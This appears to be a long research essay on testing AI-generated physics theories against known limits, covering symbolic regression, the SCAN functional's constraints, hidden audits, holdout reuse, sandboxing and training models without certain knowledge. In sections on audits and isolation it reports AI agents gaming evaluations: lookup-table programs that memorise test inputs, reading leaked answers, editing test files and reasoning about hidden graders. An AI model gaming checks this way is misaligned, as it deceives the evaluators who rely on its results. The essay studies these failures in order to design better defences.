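On the first dataset, PySR found the accepted law, c₁p/(c₂ + p), only with the penalties on. On the isobutane data, Fox and colleagues were surprised to find that the penalties lowered the shares of PySR's formulas that met the second and third constraints by about ten percentage points each. PySR also kept finding (c₁p + c₂)/(c₃ + p), which fits the isobutane data well but predicts adsorbed gas at zero pressure.

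On the methane data, PySR found a formula that violated the constraints but fitted better than the accepted law, and the penalty was too small to cancel that advantage. A better fit can make up for a failed limit in this way whenever both count toward one score. A checker who judges finished theories can prevent this by scoring limits separately and rejecting any theory that fails one, since no later candidate has to evolve from it.

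The accepted law for the last dataset fails the third constraint, which covers all positive pressures. The law, called BET after its three discoverers, describes molecules that pile up in several layers. The amount it predicts goes to infinity as the pressure approaches the point where the gas turns liquid, and the law doesn't apply beyond that point. Restricting the constraint to pressures where BET applies would have removed the conflict. Neither program rediscovered BET, but the constraint can't be the main reason, because PySR also missed BET when run without penalties and the Bayesian program never used that constraint.

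Results were equally mixed for a simpler target, Newton's law of gravity. In *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints*, Medina, Gangan and colleagues (2023) penalised formulas that broke a known property of the law, testing one property at a time. Requiring the force to grow without bound at zero distance raised the rediscovery rate by about 10%. Constraining its behaviour at large distances, its steady decrease or its sign lowered the rate. The researchers suggest that a single 1/r term is enough to meet the first requirement, whereas the others may need more intricate formulas or admit many wrong ones. They later applied constraints only early in the search.

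### What current systems constrain

Several recent systems impose units or symmetries, which are easier to check automatically than limits. *DISCOVER* (Gajera, Sotoudeh and colleagues, 2026) filters out formulas with mismatched units early, and warns that overly strict constraints may exclude valid formulas. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) builds units and symmetry into the grammar that generates its formulas, so no candidate can break them. The system's error outside the training range was 0.063, versus 0.162 for PySR. All three radiation laws would pass a units check, because x has no units.

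Shape constraints are more like limits. In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger and de Franca (2021) restricted a formula's values and slopes over whole ranges. Both of their constrained methods produced formulas with the required shape, unlike the ordinary versions. The polynomial-based method predicted the test data best, but its formulas were significantly larger.

Systems based on language models now put physical constraints into the reward. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises mismatched units, non-differentiable formulas, and redundant terms, which pushes the model towards shorter formulas. The penalty for non-differentiability would count against the conditional radiation law, which jumps at x = 0.1, but not against the smooth interpolation. *SymbolicLM* (2026) combines a reward for physical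 constraints with rewards for the right structure and valid syntax. The trained model recovered the exact structure 58% of the time on a standard set of physics formulas, but that result reflects the whole method, not just the constraints.

*Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) sends a failed formula back to a language model with the reason for the failure and a suggested fix. The model must then change the formula to fix that failure. This repairs genuine mistakes efficiently, but it also gives the model all the information it needs to write a patch.

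*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested language models on scientific data with explicit physical criteria and found that they still struggle to balance fit with scientific validity. They also often failed to pick the best law from their own candidates.

### Density functionals and the 17 constraints of SCAN

Density functional theory has the most explicit list of required limits of any field. Chemists and physicists use it to calculate the energy of molecules and solids from the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point. The theory would be exact if anyone could compute one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation energy, which reflects how electrons avoid one another. In practice, researchers use approximate formulas for it, called density functionals, which they compare and improve. Each functional takes the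 whole density and returns one number.

Theorists have proved many constraints on the exact functional, although they can't write it down. *Strongly Constrained and Appropriately Normed Semilocal Density Functional* (Sun, Ruzsinszky and Perdew, 2015) introduces a functional, SCAN, and lists 17 constraints that a functional of its type can satisfy. SCAN satisfies all of them. The table groups the constraints by kind.

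| Kind | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Signs and bounds (5) | Exchange energy is negative; correlation energy is never positive; exchange has a bound for two electrons; the total has a general bound and a tighter one for two electrons |
| Exact relations (4) | A formula links exchange energies for different spins; shrinking the density evenly by some factor multiplies the exchange energy by that factor; one electron has no correlation energy; energies of separate systems add up |
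| Nearly uniform density (3) | Exchange matches a known series to fourth order in the density's gradient; correlation matches its series to second order; the electrons respond correctly to a weak disturbance |
| Extreme densities (5) | Correlation behaves correctly at very high density and at very low density; exchange and correlation each stay finite per electron when the density is squeezed flat; spin hardly matters at very low density |

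The last two groups contain eight limit checks, two of which state the order to match. Even the full list doesn't determine a single formula, because "there are still infinitely many ways to satisfy these constraints", as Sun and colleagues write. They set seven remaining constants by fitting them to systems such as rare-gas atoms, and used no molecules or solids held together by chemical bonds.

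SCAN itself has the form of a patch. A quantity α distinguishes regions with a single electron orbital (α = 0) from nearly uniform ones (α close to 1), and a weight that depends on α blends two formulas, one for each kind of region. All the weight's derivatives are zero at α = 1, so the blend doesn't change the known series there at any order. Unlike a gamed theory, SCAN has independent grounds for both formulas, and its designers tested the blend on systems they hadn't fitted.

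SCAN did well on those tests. Its average error in the spacing of atoms was 0.016 ångströms for 20 solids. TPSS, an older functional that has the same ingredients but lacks four of the constraints, had an error of 0.043. M06-L, with 35 constants fitted to chemical data, did slightly better than SCAN on 223 molecules but had an error of 0.069 on the solids. The constraints don't account for all of SCAN's accuracy, because its designers also fitted it to systems that TPSS had not used.

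Matching one more term can make a functional worse. SCAN's very flat weight causes numerical problems, and a smoother successor, r2SCAN, drops the fourth-order term for exchange. Furness, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Construction of meta-GGA functionals through restoration of exact constraint adherence*, restored that term in r4SCAN and concluded that r2SCAN seems more accurate in general. On a large set of chemical tests, r2SCAN's overall error was 7.5 kcal/mol, compared with 8.6 for SCAN, with the same long-range attraction correction applied to both. The extra term helps only where the density is nearly uniform, and forcing a formula to match it there can distort the formula elsewhere. Ranking functionals by the number of constraints they meet would put SCAN above r2SCAN.

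The order of two limits matters in this field too. The Tao–Mo functional recovers the limits of uniform density, slowly varying density and a single orbital. Furness, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the order-of-limits problem and lattice constant performance of the Tao-Mo Functional*, examined the factor by which the functional multiplies the exchange energy of a uniform electron gas. This factor depends on α and on p, the dimensionless squared gradient of the density. It is 1.0137 if p goes to zero before α, and 1.1132 if α goes to zero first. This jump is a fault in the functional, unlike the pendulum's two answers, which describe two real situations. It affects real materials because both quantities approach zero at the centre of a stretched chemical bond.

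Tao and Mo had noticed the jump and dismissed it as harmless. Their functional predicted crystal volumes as accurately as SCAN did, so a test of volumes would not have revealed the problem. But its average error for the pressures at which six materials change structure was 5.9 gigapascals, compared with 2.1 for SCAN. *A way of resolving the order-of-limit problem of Tao-Mo semilocal functional* (2020) later removed the jump, and the predicted pressures moved closer to experiment. This improvement links the error to the jump more directly than the comparison with SCAN does, because SCAN differs from the Tao–Mo functional in many other ways.

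## Keeping the checks hidden from the generator

A checker can make patching harder by keeping some of the tests secret. A generator may know every established result in a field and still not know which ones the checker will use.

### Setting up the audit

The checker first divides the known limits into two groups: open limits, which the generator may use to build its theory, and audit limits, which the checker withholds. It never mentions the audit limits to the generator or rewards it for meeting them. An audit limit shouldn't follow from the open ones. If Newton's law of gravity is open, for example, auditing Kepler's laws of planetary motion adds no independent check, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better audit, because a Newtonian calculation gives only half the measured angle.

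The generator then commits to a fixed theory, including the value of every constant, the conditions the theory covers and the measurable quantity that each symbol stands for. If the symbols' meanings weren't fixed, the generator could rescue a failed prediction by reinterpreting one. The checker draws the limits for this audit only after the theory is fixed, so that nobody can leak the selection beforehand. The draw should preferably be random, which keeps a sympathetic checker from picking limits that the theory obviously passes.

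The checker keeps the scoring code and reference values out of the generator's workspace throughout, and decides in advance how many theories the generator may submit. With twelve audit limits and four per audit, the checker can test three theories on new limits before having to reuse any.

Software testers already withhold tests from AI agents. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests exercise each feature of a program separately, and the held-out tests combine the features. Every leading agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but gaps remained on the held-out ones, especially for smaller models. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. Limit audits can also combine conditions, if an established result covers the combination. For example, starlight passing the Sun combines the highest possible speed with weak gravity.

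A failed audit doesn't prove that a generator gamed the open checks, since an honest theory can also be wrong. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same point about programs, and counts a program as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers. Passing the audit doesn't prove that a theory is sound, either. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports three cases in which a coding agent's program passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the general problem, because the test cases were too poorly spread to expose the failure.

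### Why a withheld check counts for more

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, compare predicting a fact with building a theory to fit it, which philosophers call accommodation. They explain the difference by overfitting, which means matching the data so closely that the theory also matches their accidents and errors. A curve with ten adjustable constants can pass exactly through ten measurements and miss the eleventh by a wide margin. They suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it includes no guard against overfitting. A successful prediction is reassuring because an overfitted theory would probably have failed.

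For example, suppose a checker thinks a theory is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If the generator has tuned the theory to the limits it can see, the theory will pass those checks whether or not it is sound, so the probability that it is sound stays at 50%. If a sound theory would always pass the withheld check and an unsound one would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises that probability to 91%.

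Some philosophers reply that evidence supports a theory equally well whether it was found before or after the theory was proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this view to John Stuart Mill, who thought that successful predictions mainly "impress the ignorant vulgar", and to John Maynard Keynes, who called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds, rather than the timing, make it stronger. Colin Howson added a counterexample to the idea that a theory gets no support from data it was built to fit. If someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, returning each before the next draw, and 300 are black, the data strongly support the conclusion that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though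 that conclusion came entirely from those data.

Howson's example works because everyone knows how the draws happen, and only one number is left to estimate. A checker rarely knows as much about a generator, which may have tried thousands of formulas and chosen its assumptions freely. Patrick Maher's thought experiment is closer to the checker's situation. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, repeats them and guesses the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Even if both give the same sequence, the second person's last guess deserves more trust, because they seem to have a reliable method. A withheld check also gives evidence about how the generator works, though a checker who could follow the whole derivation would need this evidence less.

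This argument doesn't depend on whether the theory came before the result. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that even Maher's analysis gives timing no scientifically significant role. Many philosophers ask whether the theorist used the result to build the theory, a standard called use-novelty. By this standard an old result can still be a real test, which matters because limit checks nearly always involve old results. Critics object that this makes a theory's standing depend on what its author was thinking. With an AI generator, the checker can inspect the prompts and rewards, but can't tell from them whether the model relied on a limit it had learned in training.

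### How repeated audits leak

Suppose each wrong theory has an independent 10% chance of passing an audit by luck. The chance that at least one passes then rises quickly as the generator submits more of them.

| Theories submitted | Audit with a 10% chance of a lucky pass | Audit with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% |

This can happen even if the generator gets no feedback, because someone can submit 50 theories and present the one that passed. In the earlier example, a pass by the best of 50 would leave the probability of soundness at about 50%. The 0.1% in the last column is the chance of lucky passes on all three limits, at 10% each, if a lucky pass on one doesn't make a pass on the others more likely. That condition fails when one patch covers two of the limits.

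Feedback makes the problem worse because each pass-or-fail answer reveals up to one bit about the audit. Reporting the limits separately gives the generator one such answer per limit. Suppose a theory contains ten either-or choices, and each of ten audit limits depends on a different one. If the checker reports every limit separately, the generator can reverse the choices that failed and pass on its second attempt. If the checker reports only whether the theory passed all ten, each failure rules out just one of 1,024 combinations.

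The safest arrangement for a small set of limits is therefore to report only the overall verdict and stop at the first pass. Until then every verdict is "fail", so the generator could have written all its submissions in advance. If each wrong theory has at most a 0.1% chance of passing a randomly drawn set of limits, the chance that any of 50 wrong theories passes is at most 5%, even if the generator revises its theory after every failure.

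AI research agents usually choose their final model by its score on the same validation data that guided their search, and this reuse already hurts their performance. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine-learning competitions in which choosing by the true test score instead raised the agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap partly to this reuse and partly to agents gaming scores they report themselves.

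### The reusable holdout and its costs

Statisticians have studied the same problem with holdout data, which is set aside to test conclusions drawn from the rest of the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst looking for variables that predict a yes-or-no label. The data had 10,000 variables, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. The labels were random, so no method could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the variables.

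They also proved a bound on the harm from such reuse. If a test has probability β of misleading the analyst when used fresh, revealing k bits about the holdout can raise the bound on that probability to 2^k · β. For a one-in-a-million risk, the bound rises to about one in a thousand after ten bits, and after twenty bits it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could already compute. The analyst then learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When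 the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 variables carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of the answers exceed the threshold. However, its answers are less precise, it can detect only a limited number of failures, and it needs a large holdout of independent random samples. Under the constants in the proof, answering 50 questions to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 2.5 million examples, even if only one answer on the training data is badly off. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with far fewer examples.

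A list of a dozen limits is much too short for this method, and the limits aren't random samples from anything. A checker could use the established formula to generate thousands of test points within one regime, but a regime patch would pass at all of them. The principle of revealing as little as possible still applies. Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which gives only yes-or-no answers and separately caps the number of questions and the number of failures. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method that also answers only yes or no and is intended to confirm a finding just before publication, much like an audit of a finished theory.

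### Isolating the workspace

Some scientific AI systems already hide the answers from the generator. Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, had Claude Sonnet 5 tune twelve parameters of a simulated universe until the clustering of its matter matched a target. They had produced the target by running the simulation with parameter values they chose, and they kept those values in a folder named "judge" that the agent couldn't see from its sandbox, a closed-off working environment. A program outside the sandbox scored each trial. They also instructed the agent to write down its reasoning before each trial's result came in, so that it couldn't present hindsight as prediction.

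This setup hides the true parameter values from the agent but doesn't hide the test, since the agent sees the target and its score after every trial. The agent matched the target after a median of 8.5 simulations, compared with 17.5 for a standard optimiser. But some parameters in the successful runs ended up further from their true values than they had started, because different combinations can produce nearly the same clustering. Tirapongprasert and Ho attribute this to the physics of the measurement, not to a fault in the agent. A checker could test the parameters against a second kind of measurement that separates those combinations and is withheld from the agent.

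Isolation often fails because someone overlooks a gap. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in 2025 on a search of the center's evaluation logs for cheating. On one programming benchmark, agents solved the task in 0.1% of logs by looking up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. On a security benchmark, they succeeded in 4.8% of logs by crashing a server with traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Both figures are lower bounds. CAISI also describes a case in which agents found an answer accidentally left in a readable configuration file.

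CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends scoring with checks the agent doesn't know about, removing files that give away solutions, and preventing edits to anything used in scoring. The center now runs its coding evaluations without internet access. In its programming tests, several agents had edited the test files but gained nothing because the scorer restored the originals before scoring.

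### Limits that are easy to guess

The main weakness of a hidden audit is that a mature field has few surprising limits. In Cybench, another of the center's security benchmarks, the answer to each task is a secret string. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis tried to guess one at least once, and none succeeded. But a generator that proposes a theory of gravity can easily guess that the checker will test planetary orbits, the bending of light and gravitational waves. The problem is worse in density functional theory, because the paper on the SCAN functional lists all 17 constraints, so hiding five of them from the prompt would conceal very little.

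Coding agents already make guesses of this kind. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues a form of reward hacking called "evaluator-aware patching", in which an agent reasons about hidden tests or the grading process when deciding on its final change.

An audit quickly becomes less useful as the generator gets better at guessing the limits. Suppose the checker draws four of twelve audit limits, and the generator has patched its theory at nine of the twelve. The theory passes 25% of the time. With eleven patched it passes 67% of the time, and with all twelve it always passes. Testing all twelve would catch any limit the generator missed, but it would leave no unused limits for testing the next theory.

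Less famous limits are harder to guess, but they have often been tested less, so a theory may fail the check because the limit itself is wrong. Whether a checker can instead use a model that never learned the limits is a separate problem. Random probes can test conditions that aren't on any list of limits. A measurement that nobody has made yet is the hardest to leak, but it requires a new experiment, which limit checks were supposed to avoid.

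## Whether a generator can be kept ignorant of the known limits

A generator that had never learned the established results couldn't guess which of them a hidden audit contains, and would have nothing from which to build a patch. Cutting a language model off from the internet is the simplest way to attempt this, but it changes little because current models have already learned so much physics.

### What models can do without the internet

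Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 problems with unpublished answers from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem would typically take a leading expert up to a day. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, for example by changing five spacetime dimensions to four, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Five AI agents then tried all the problems, both with web search and without internet access.

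| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without internet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The total for all five agents fell only from 177 to 174 out of 250. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers that the agents mostly didn't have in front of them, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. Each agent attempted the problems only once per condition, so a difference of a few problems may be due to chance. Some answers may also have leaked, because some contributors used AI tools to work them out.

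An agent may sometimes have derived a formula instead of remembering it, but that doesn't help the checker, since a generator can patch a theory equally well with either.

Telling a model to ignore what it has learned is unreliable too. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked leading models to write as people of an earlier period. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the responses contained disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with x as of 1914", which nobody in 1914 would have written. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that such instructions work worst when the later knowledge is only causally connected to the question. A model told to forget relativity might therefore never mention it, but still avoid approaches relativity showed to be dead ends.

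### Training only on old text

A more thorough method is to train a model from scratch on text from before a cutoff date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on knowledge up to about 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that Hassabis would count success as artificial general intelligence. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he thinks today's systems would clearly fail.

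A 1911 cutoff would not hide the Newtonian limit, however, because Newton published his law of gravity in 1687. Limit checks compare a new theory with older results, and a cutoff removes only the newer ones. The model could also learn about the small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's law fails to explain. It could not learn how much the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919. The cutoff therefore leaves the checker some known results that the model has not seen, but the most famous limits remain in the training text.

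The dates are more favorable for thermal radiation. Wien published his high-frequency law in 1896, and Rayleigh published the low-frequency law in 1900, a few months before Planck found the full formula. A model trained on text up to the end of 1899 could have learned the first limit but not the second, so a checker could use the second to test the model's theory.

Several historical language models now exist. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest one they knew of. They trained it on English text from before 1931, a cutoff too late to hide relativity or most of early quantum mechanics. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has an earlier cutoff and a smaller corpus. According to a summary on daily.dev, Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with 80 billion tokens (words or parts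 of words) of training text and five cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

Luo and colleagues tested several of these models for leakage, meaning knowledge from after the cutoff. They asked about 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025, and a modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information that wasn't in the question. The table gives the results for the conversational versions.

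| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column may understate how much later text the weaker models were trained on. TypewriterLM could describe only a fifth of the events from before its cutoff, so its failure to describe later events is weak evidence that its training data contained no later text. The average is also the wrong measure for a checker, who needs one particular result to be missing. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter designed to remove later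 documents.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that date a journal by the year its series began. This fault would be especially damaging in physics, where most results appear in journals. The *Philosophical Magazine*, for example, began in 1798 and published Bohr's theory of the atom in 1913, so a record of this kind would let Bohr's papers into the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff.

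Modern software can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription systems inserted present-day facts into scanned pages, so they used older systems, even though those make more mistakes. They then used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. After that training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They trained TypewriterLM for conversation only on responses built from the words of old documents and a short list of function words.

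### Showing an old model new evidence

GPT-1900 comes closest to Hassabis's test. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained by reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for evidence including the photoelectric effect, thermal radiation and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

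Such a score is poor evidence of rediscovery, because explaining why an old theory fails is a much smaller task than proposing a new one with the right limits. The reward may also reveal part of the answer if the person or model assigning it has been trained in modern physics.

The cutoff is also less strict than the name suggests. The standard GPT-1900 base includes some later text, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a cleaner alternative. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the starting point for the project's physics reasoning models, was trained further on physics texts from before 1905, which could have included Planck's radiation law of 1900. A sibling model, *GPT-1905*, has information about Planck's early work but not special relativity. Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question in their account of talkie but don't report an attempt to answer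 it.

### Removing a subject from the training text

Developers could instead train on modern text and filter out one subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. But they could still use the information when it appeared in their prompt, so a filtered generator would have to work without a literature search.

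The result for text on biological weapons may not carry over to famous limits. That text is a small and fairly distinct part of biology, whereas Newton's laws appear in school exercises, engineering manuals and video game code. A filter strict enough to remove every trace of them would also remove much of the mechanics that a generator needs to build a theory. Specialised limits are better candidates for filtering. For example, few texts outside the density functional literature discuss how correlation energy behaves at very low density, so developers could filter out that constraint without losing much else.

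### Removing a result after training

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces some piece of knowledge, and it takes far less compute than training a new model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes using it to test scientific discovery. The tester removes a result and everything that would reveal it, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas and other statements that imply it. The model then has to derive the result from permitted assumptions. If it succeeds and the removal was complete, it can't have recalled the result from training.

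The weakness of removing known limits from a generator is that the removal may be incomplete. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, using only some of those facts. They then tested the models on other facts from the set that could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so the methods had mostly suppressed the facts rather than erased them.

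A generator could regain knowledge of withheld limits in the same way during ordinary use. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn ten limits, then rewards it for recovering five that the checker has disclosed. That training might also restore the model's knowledge of the other five, although Deeb and Roger did not test limits of physical theories. If the model then passed an audit on the withheld five, the checker couldn't tell whether it had worked them out or remembered them.

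### Worlds with different laws

The fourth route is to invent a world in which the known limits are false. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) proposes artificial worlds with hidden laws as a test of whether AI systems can build theories. The designer of such a world also knows the right answer under all conditions, including those between the limits, where no one checking a new theory of the real world can know it.

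Two benchmarks from 2025 work partly this way. *NewtonBench* (Zheng and colleagues) contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, in which an agent has to find an altered version of a known law by experimenting in a simulation. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee and colleagues) rewrites familiar equations in unfamiliar forms and adds invented terms to others. The best system at the time found the correct formula for 31.5% of its 239 problems. That figure is old, and it doesn't measure how much earlier systems had relied on memory, because it reflects both the difficulty of the search and the loss of familiar formulas.

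*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Dong Zhang, 2026) shows more directly how memory interferes. Zhang gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of how objects behave in an imaginary world. Each model had to infer the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and then review its own work. A run passed only if the model got the first three steps right.

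| World | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity, not mass times acceleration | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World, with altered laws in four areas of physics | 0 of 15 |

In Decay World the models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the size wrong because they reverted to real physics. If a constant force pushes a body from rest for twice as long, the body travels four times as far in the real world but only twice as far in the first world, where force equals mass times velocity. A model that predicts "farther" is right under both laws, so only the predicted distance shows which law it used.

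The models were also poor at detecting their own errors. In at least two thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model's review reported none. Dong Zhang did not run the same steps with the real laws of physics, so the study can't show how much of the failure is due to the altered laws. All three models are also older than GPT-6 Astra.

Similar errors appeared in TheoPhysEval. On a four-dimensional problem, Gemini and GLM used a published paper's formulas, which hold only in five dimensions. On another problem, Opus took its starting data from a related paper, although the problem specified different data.

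A checker can use an invented world to detect limits that a generator has inserted from memory. If the generator's theory of that world recovers a limit that holds only in the real one, the limit must have come from memory, because it can't have come from the evidence the generator received. A theory about the real world wouldn't reveal the insertion, because the remembered limit is correct there.

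If a generator builds sound theories of invented worlds, its method can work without a known answer to copy. This doesn't show that any theory it proposes about the real world is sound, because the known answers are available again when it works on real gravity, and it may go back to copying them.

### Working out what is missing

All four routes also face the problem that a capable model can infer a missing fact from the facts that remain. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No training document named the city, but the models could identify it as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning first. Models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could also state the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable at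 the time, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns.

Later work found that models infer more than one fact in this way. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained models to use outdated names for birds, without mentioning the date in the training data. The models then behaved as if they were living in the nineteenth century on unrelated topics too, and one cited the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The models had already learned about Paris and the nineteenth century, so these experiments show that a model can use indirect clues to identify something it already knows about, but not that it can discover an unknown law.

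In physics, though, a model may need only standard methods to reconstruct a limit. The low-frequency radiation law is an extreme example. In classical physics the energy of the radiation can depend only on the frequency ν, the thermal energy kT and the speed of light c. The law has to give energy per unit volume and per unit of frequency, and exactly one product of powers of these quantities has the right units:

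ν²kT/c³

This is the Rayleigh–Jeans law, apart from a factor of 8π. At a fixed temperature it is proportional to x², the form that the checker tests. Rayleigh derived his version in 1900 from the rule, already known to physicists, that energy is shared equally among all the ways a system can vibrate. The model with the 1899 cutoff would therefore have what it needed to derive the withheld limit.

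To keep the generator ignorant of this limit, a developer would also have to remove the equal-sharing rule and the method of comparing units, and without those tools the generator would do theory poorly. The problem gets worse as generators improve, because a more capable one can reconstruct more from the same premises. TheoPhysEval can't separate recall from derivation, but nearly all of its problems required agents to extend published work correctly, which is the same skill.

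### What ignorance costs

The historical models show how much ability a model loses under a strict cutoff. Luo and colleagues tested them on an easier and a harder set of multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%. Qwen3-4B is a modern model with 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 55.8% | 35.6% |
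| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The tests exaggerate the difference somewhat, because they use modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of common-sense questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design and computing budget trained on modern web text. Dropping the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 halved the gap between the two models, which scored about equally on basic language and arithmetic.

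Poor transcription explains part of the remaining loss in ability. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on raw machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance that human transcriptions gave for the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. Better transcription could recover some of the lost ability, but the supply of old text is finite. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far below the systems that can do research-level physics.

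Keeping a generator ignorant of the known limits is much easier in symbolic regression. A program such as PySR isn't trained on textbooks, so its only information about physics is what the user builds into the data, the permitted operations and the scoring. If it recovers a limit that the user did not build in, it can't have done so from memory. But it returns a formula without assumptions or a derivation, so it can't replace a generator that proposes theories.

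A checker could still learn something from a matched pair like talkie and its twin that it could not learn from either model alone. If the model without a limit in its training text recovered that limit about as often as its twin, remembering the limit would not explain why the twin passed. The comparison is useful only if both models can propose theories worth testing, but talkie's successful computer programs were still one-liners or small changes to examples it had been shown.

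### Limits that no text contains

A checker can leave the generator's knowledge intact and withhold a limit that nobody has published. The checker takes an established theory, works out what it predicts for some unpublished combination of conditions, and keeps the answer private. This requires no cutoff, filter or unlearning, and the generator's capability doesn't have to be limited. TheoPhysEval took a similar approach, with contributors altering their own calculations.

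The protection comes from the number of possible combinations, which is too large for a generator to patch one by one. The difficulty of the calculation offers no such protection. GPT-6 Astra solved the TheoPhysEval problems at an average cost of under $3 each, so it could probably derive many such limits if it knew which ones to derive.

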